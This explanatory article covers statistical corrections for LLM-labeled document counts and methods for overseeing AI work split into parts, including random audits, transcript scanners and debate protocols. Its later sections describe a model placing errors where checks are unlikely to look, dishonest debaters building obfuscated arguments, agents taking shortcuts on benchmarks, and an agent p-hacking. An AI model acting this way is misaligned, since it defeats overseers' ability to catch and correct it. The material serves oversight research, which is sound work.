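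The manufacturer could use a labeled test set in which half the letters report an injury, even if the share in the corpus is different, as long as the filter's recall and specificity are the same in both. They would differ if, for example, the test set contained unusually clear descriptions of injuries.

Pinterest doesn't always apply the correction. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use it when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. The manufacturer's filter has a false alarm rate of 3% and a measured share of 4.74%, so the correction is clearly needed.

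### A correction that makes a comparison worse

Error rates that are right on average can be wrong for each group. In the earlier example, toasters and heaters each had 200 injury letters out of 10,000, but the filter's specificity was 0.97 for toasters and 0.94 for heaters. Suppose the manufacturer corrects both counts with the average, 0.955:

| | Toasters | Heaters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True injury letters | 200 | 200 | 400 |
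| Filter's count | 474 | 768 | 1,242 |
| Count corrected with the average specificity | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The correction makes the total right, but it also makes heaters appear 13 times as dangerous as toasters, although their uncorrected counts differed by only 62%. The correction needs separate error rates for each product.

Fiedler studied this problem for models that grade other models' answers. The correction divides by r + s − 1, so any error in the numerator grows as that number shrinks. On the biology questions, where the judges had reversed the ranking of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, r + s − 1 for Mistral Large was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Dividing by 0.09 makes an error 11 times as large. In simulations where r + s − 1 was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, applying the same correction to both produced more bias than applying none.

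### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids recall and specificity altogether. People label a random sample of the corpus, and the analyst calculates

corrected share = model's share in the corpus + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

Suppose people find 20 injury letters in a random sample of 1,000, and the filter accepts 47 letters from the same sample. The filter's rate is 2.7 percentage points higher than the human rate. Subtracting this difference from the filter's 4.74% for the whole corpus gives a corrected estimate of 2.04%.

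The method makes no assumption about the filter's errors, but the sample must represent the corpus. If the sample were a test set where half the letters report injuries, the filter would accept fewer letters than people do, and the correction would be +3.5 points. The corrected share would then be 8.2%, further from the true share than the uncorrected estimate.

Chen and colleagues found that estimates of recall and specificity varied considerably when there were few labels, while prediction-powered methods were more stable. But a corrected estimate can be less precise than one made from the human labels alone. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that this happens when the difference between the human and model labels varies more than the human labels do. That is true of the manufacturer's filter, because its false alarms outnumber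 the real injury letters.

A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the model's answers a weight λ:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ·(model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample).

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The analyst estimates the best λ from the sample, and for the manufacturer it would be about 0.38. Here is roughly how precise the estimate of 2,000 injury letters would be if people labeled 1,000 letters:

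| Method | 95% margin of error, in letters |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | ±1,240 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1,090 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±870 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.38 | ±710 |
| 500 accepted and 500 rejected letters, weighted by group size | ±430 |

In this example, the filter is more useful for choosing which letters people read than for labeling them. This ranking would change with a better filter or a more common kind of letter.

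All these methods need new human labels for each new question. That rules them out for a product such as SignalCount, which has to answer in seconds. A model could replace the human labelers, but Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues note that a typical call to their judge model takes 3.7 seconds and one in ten takes at least 7.7.

### Design-based supervised learning

The manufacturer might also want to know whether injuries become more common as a product ages. This calls for a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with another, and correcting the total number of injuries isn't enough. Design-based supervised learning corrects the label of every letter before the regression:

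1. The analyst chooses the probability πᵢ that a person reads letter i. It can differ between letters, for example by product or by the model's answer.
2. People label the letters selected in this way.
3. From these labels, the analyst fits a prediction gᵢ of the human label, based on the model's answer and other facts such as the product's age. Each letter's prediction comes from a fit that didn't use that letter.
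4. Each letter gets a corrected label. For an unread letter this is gᵢ, and for a read letter with human label yᵢ it is gᵢ + (yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ.
5. The analyst runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose a letter has a prediction of 0.4 and a 10% chance of being read. Its corrected label is 0.4 if nobody reads the letter, 6.4 if someone reads it and finds an injury, and −3.6 if someone reads it and finds none. The corrected label equals the true label on average, even though single values can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1 if the letter reports an injury, and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−3.6) = 0 if it doesn't.

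A poor prediction therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that, for a simple average, the correction is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

| Method | What the labeled letters must be like | What must be true of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | They can have a different share of injuries from the corpus | Recall and specificity are the same as in the corpus |
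| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of the corpus | Nothing |
| Design-based supervised learning | Every letter has a known chance of selection above zero | Nothing |

All three methods also assume that the human labels are correct. An analyst who labels only the letters with the lowest model confidence breaks the rule in the last row, because the other letters had no chance of selection.

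### Do corrections beat human labels alone?

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (June 2025). They used four datasets, such as product reviews and short biographies, and labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, they ran a regression with expert labels for every text, then measured how close each method came to the regression's estimates using only some of those labels.

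On average, both methods gave more accurate estimates than the same number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than the other method, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, for reasons that were not identified. Each test used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

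Baumann and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in their study of LLM hacking, which found wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses even with the best models. They tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce that risk. These combined three ways of choosing the texts (at random, by the model's low confidence, or by predicted error) with three ways of using the labels. Where a method also used model labels, they tried three ways of choosing the model. The choice of texts made little difference, but the use of the labels mattered a great deal:

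| Use of the human labels | False positives | Missed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, with 100 texts | About 10% | Moderate |
| Human labels where available and model labels elsewhere | 30–38% | Fewest |
| Both kinds, with a statistical correction | Close to the intended 5% for the best method | Up to 60 percentage points more than without correction |

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones barely helps, because the model's errors remain in all the other texts. The corrections remove this bias, but the result then depends largely on the human sample, which is often too small to detect a real difference. For many of the additional missed effects, 100 labels were too few to support a conclusion, and the uncorrected analysis only appeared to have more evidence.

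With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, the lowest of any method on average. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labeled texts, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measure how far an estimate is from the full-data result, while Baumann and colleagues check whether the two fall on the same side of a significance threshold. A correction can bring the estimate closer to the full-data result without making it much more likely to fall on the same side of the threshold. Baumann and colleagues also average over many older and weaker models.

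A test with newer models suggests that a good correction helps moderately. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, asking each model for probabilities instead of a single label. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, design-based supervised learning with these probabilities had 8–21% less error than the same number of human labels alone. With a reduction of that size, researchers could use about 15–38% fewer human labels and get the same error as from human labels alone.

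The simpler prediction-powered correction was less reliable. When Wang and Li reduced the probabilities to single labels, this correction did worse than human labels alone for all three models on the comments and the protest reports. Keeping the probabilities cut its error by 3–21% and the error of design-based supervised learning by 1–4%. The manufacturer could therefore store the probability of "yes" for each letter along with the answer, at little extra cost.

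### When the human labels are wrong

If people wrongly mark 1% of ordinary letters as injuries, a larger sample brings the corrected count closer to 2,980 instead of the true 2,000, and narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

One solution is to have an expert review some of the human labels. In the method Chew and Williams (2026) describe in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, two people label each sampled letter, and an expert decides the labels for a random part of the sample. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the model's labels.

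The expert can spend more time on letters where the two people disagree, but letters where they agree also need some chance of review, since both may have missed the same sentence. In one simulation with 50,000 items, people labeled about 5,000 and the expert reviewed about 1,250 of these. When the other human labels contained useful information, the method had 10–17% less error than using only the expert's labels, across the simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments. The method still treats the expert's decision as the truth.

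### Correcting without human labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) replaces human labels with labels from three or more models. With three models and a yes-or-no question, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Their shares add up to 100%, so only seven of them can vary freely. If the models' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and each model's recall and specificity. The analyst can then solve for all seven if the models do better than chance.

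But models often make the same mistakes, so Egami and Shin require independence only among texts with similar measured features, such as length, difficulty or topic. This allows all the models to make mistakes on long letters, for example, if the analyst includes length among the features.

If every model labels a burning smell as an injury and no measured feature captures this error, the method will count their agreement as evidence of real injuries. With four or more models, the analyst can test whether the answers fit the assumption, but passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Egami and Shin see their method as a complement to methods based on human labels, for use when those labels are too expensive or difficult to obtain.

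### Where to spend a labeling budget

An analyst with several questions or products has to divide the human labels among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of labels for task q should be proportional to

√(w·A / c),

where w is the importance of the task, c is the cost of a label, and A is the variance that remains after the best use of the model's answers. A task with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many labels.

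A is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it as labeling proceeds. Each new label goes to the task where it seems likely to reduce the error most for its cost, with some preference for tasks that are still uncertain. On artificial data, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal division to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey of 68 questions, where a model predicted people's answers, it needed at most 4.5% fewer.

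The savings are small when the tasks are similar. If toasters and heaters are equally important and a label costs the same for both, the rule gives heaters only about 10% more labels, even though they have twice the false alarm rate. Dividing the labels equally would be nearly as good, as long as each product has its own sample.

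## What this implies for overseeing AI work split into many parts

AI systems now do more work than people have time to check, from labeling 100,000 letters to writing large programs. One proposal for overseeing such work is factored cognition, which splits a task into parts so small that a person can do or check each one with very little context. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a version for training models that combines the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question.

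The manufacturer's pipeline already has this form, since each model call handles one letter. The hope that people can oversee the whole by checking some of the parts depends on three premises:

- A person can judge each part without seeing the others.
- The parts that people check represent the parts they don't check.
- If the parts are sound, so is the whole.

### Judging each part alone

A reader can usually tell from one letter whether it reports an injury, but has to read two letters to decide whether they describe the same accident.

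Ought (2020), a research organization, tested whether people can judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations even if it was false. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant judged single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, without seeing the rest of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

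With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and with another plausible set, precision fell from 0.91 to 0.60. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

When participants accepted a false claim, it was usually because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotations, which called the activists "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, but no short quotation could show this.

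Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize sections of a book and then summarize the summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model had only that passage, and it summarized the invitation as a marriage proposal.

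Supporters of factored cognition can reply that these tasks were badly split. Ought suggested using simpler steps and larger arguments, and letting critics explain what is missing instead of only quoting. Wu and colleagues already gave the model summaries of earlier sections, and suggested that a model could learn where to split the text. These changes should help when a part needs only a little more context, but they also give people more to read.

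Checking the parts is already a lot of work. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) used AI agents for much of its analysis of 40 software systems. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments about the results, but for the two largest steps they checked only a random sample of up to 40 items per system.

### Average error and rare severe errors

A random sample measures the overall error rate well but can easily miss rare, serious errors. Suppose the work has 100,000 parts, of which 3,000 contain a minor mistake and 10 contain a serious one, such as rejecting a letter that reports a death. Checking 1,000 parts at random will usually estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point, but it has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10 serious errors.

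If people check a share f of the parts, and k parts are seriously wrong, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Serious errors in 100,000 parts | Chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

If the work contained 10 serious errors, people would have to check about 26% of the parts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and they would still miss about seven on average.

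These figures assume that the checker recognizes every serious error. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for imperfect checkers of transcripts, the records of what an AI agent wrote and did during a task. They calculate that to rule out a flaw affecting 5% or more of transcripts, people who notice 80% of cases must read about 75 transcripts without finding the flaw. A model that notices half the cases must read about 120.

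Rare errors can do more damage than all the others combined. If a minor mistake costs $1 and a serious one costs $1 million, the 10 serious errors are 0.3% of the mistakes but cause nearly all the damage. A method that minimizes average error won't necessarily find them. For example, Ye and colleagues divide human labels among tasks to make the estimates as accurate as possible overall. The analyst can give an important product more weight, but this doesn't show which of its letters contains the serious error.

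### Models that review agent transcripts

People can have a model look through all the parts and flag some for them to read, instead of relying on random checks. There may be little alternative for AI agents, since Mohl and colleagues note that an evaluation can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, which is at least 250,000 pages.

They built model-based scanners to find four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents. People then graded a sample of the transcripts, with extra cases from those that the scanners had flagged. After reweighting the sample to represent all the transcripts, the results were:

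| Flaw | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Specificity, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Specificity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can find the answer without doing the task | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| The agent can guess the answer | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| The required answer format is unclear | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| A tool fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

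The scanners' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. Some false alarms occurred because the scanners judged a transcript without enough context. For example, one test leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task, but the scanners reported the missing packages as a flaw.

The recall figures are uncertain because the flaws were rare. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases to measure a scanner's recall, but couldn't find enough. For GPT-5.4 and tool failures, the 95% interval for recall runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

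Even so, the scanners found real problems. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, some agents were supposed to run a program and read a label off the resulting chart, but they could copy the label from the program's code instead.

Models have agreed better with people on more narrowly defined questions:

- *Echoing* (2025) had a model look for conversations in which an AI agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner. The model's recall was 95.1% and its precision 86.7%.
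- For *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an agent labeled changes to reusable instructions for AI agents. People could check each label against the recorded change, and found a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 83.9%.
- *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a model judge whether agents met each of a task's subgoals. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.84 to 0.92, but the scoring counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement.

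Even a mediocre scanner can be much better than random checks for finding rare errors. Suppose a scanner with a recall of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.89 reviews 100,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain a serious error. It flags about seven of the 10, along with about 11,000 harmless transcripts. A random sample of 11,000 would contain about one of the 10.

If people read only what the scanner flags, however, they can't tell how much it misses. OpenAI has this problem with the model that monitors its own AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that people see only the interactions that appear problematic, and that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure the share of misbehavior the monitor misses in real use.

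### Errors placed to avoid checks

So far, the errors have been accidental. A model that made errors on purpose could put them in parts that it expected nobody to check. Suppose people check 1,000 of 100,000 parts, 10 of which contain a serious error. Their chance of finding at least one depends on how they choose the parts:

| Parts checked | Errors scattered at random | Errors placed by a model that knows the method |
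|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn at random after the work is finished | 10% | 10% |
| The first 1,000 | 10% | 0% |
| The 1,000 with the highest risk scores | 10% | 0% |
| 500 drawn from the 5,000 with the highest risk scores, and 500 from the rest | 10% | 5% |

Risk scores are very useful for finding accidental errors if they work. If all 10 errors are among the 5,000 riskiest parts, the method in the last row has a 65% chance of finding at least one. But a model that can predict the scores can put its errors in the other 95,000 parts, where people check only about one in 190.

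The guarantee in the first row holds wherever the errors are, but only if the model can't predict the sample or change the work afterwards, and the checker recognizes an error when reading it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A scanner's recall on accidental errors is a poor guide to its recall on errors that a model has chosen because scanners tend to miss them. The model could also make fewer errors, and if it made only one, 1,000 random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it.

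Some of the statistical corrections also still work. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning give the right count on average because they assume nothing about the model's errors. Corrections that assume stable error rates, or independent errors across models, can fail badly.

Keeping the choice of checks secret is also useful in debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can make an ambiguous statement and later change its meaning to suit the point under discussion. They solve this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't adapt its answer.

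### When sound parts make an unsound whole

Readers rated whole-book summaries significantly lower than any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. People had rated each step only against its input, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could still get a good rating. Current models write far better summaries than these 2021 models did, but rating each step against its input would not reveal an inherited mistake however good the model was.

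The combined result can also miss something that no single part should have included. If each batch mentions a defect only once, for instance, the notes on each batch leave it out. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which resentment builds through details too minor for any chapter summary.

Once documents are labeled, ordinary code can combine the labels, as in Evergreen. This removes one source of error. The program-writing model that Lee and colleagues compared with Evergreen sometimes labeled only a sample of the records, which led to wrong verdicts on claims about numbers and proportions. In one test it labeled every record, but wrong labels still changed which McDonald's location ranked first, partly because each location had few relevant reviews.

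Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A judge who checks a few steps will almost always find them correct, just as in an honest argument.

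Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard. They found no similar solution for the physics arguments.

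They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for those checks to work or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to use this distinction in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so an obfuscated argument no longer succeeds just because its error is hard to locate. But a correct argument can also lose if small changes in the probabilities would overturn it.

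*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol and explains it with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose a debater lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't support it. Each random check of a listed paper therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing the debater, and 11 checks have about a 96% chance.

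Now suppose the debater says 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single misdescribed paper could make the claim false, so an opponent would have to check 48 of the 50 for a 95% chance of finding it. The protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the debater then loses.

The debate can continue by splitting the chosen subclaim into further subclaims. If the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 25% at each of three levels, a random path down the tree has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 random paths then give a 95% chance of finding one, even in a tree with 99 subclaims at every split, which has about 970,000 claims at the bottom. This works whatever strategy the dishonest debater uses. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if all it can do with human judgments is ask for them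 one at a time.

By this standard, "two-thirds of the letters complain about delivery" is easy to check, while "no letter reports a fire" is as sensitive as a claim can be. But the manufacturer, unlike the physics debaters, can have a second model read every letter and show a person any that seem to report a fire. This is possible because an error in a document's label is confined to that document, where another reader can find it.

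### Experiments with debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with consultancy, where the judge hears only from the proposer.

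Debate raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough.

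*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models as judges, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgments improved through debate, but the results for models were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

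Another way to save effort is to check only the points where several models disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the models' reasoning into a tree and has another model compare the evidence wherever the branches divide. With small models, this was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. On one set of school math problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where most models were wrong but at least one was right. The method misses any mistake that all the models share, because it checks only where they disagree.

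### Plans and research judgments

Elasky and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a program can verify, and they leave open whether their results apply to other tasks. Most document labels can also be checked once the question is well defined.

A plan may have no such answer. Suppose the manufacturer asks an AI system whether to recall the H200 heater. The system has to weigh a few uncertain injuries against the cost of a recall and decide whether to warn customers before anyone knows the cause. Careful experts may disagree about these steps, so a checker can't simply mark each one right or wrong, and the plan has no clear error rate. One bad step can also ruin the whole plan, as one wrong move can ruin a solution to the Towers of Hanoi.

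Experts may also have good reasons for a conclusion that are hard to split into steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's confidence can rest on long experience with similar cases. Writing an argument that an outsider can check step by step may take far longer than reaching the conclusion did, and the argument may not reflect how the expert reached that conclusion.

Li and colleagues describe an AI agent carrying out a social science project in which many decisions have several reasonable answers. The agent might p-hack by comparing hundreds of subgroups and reporting only the most surprising result. Someone who checks the reported calculation will find nothing wrong with it. To notice the p-hacking, they need a list of all the comparisons the agent made.
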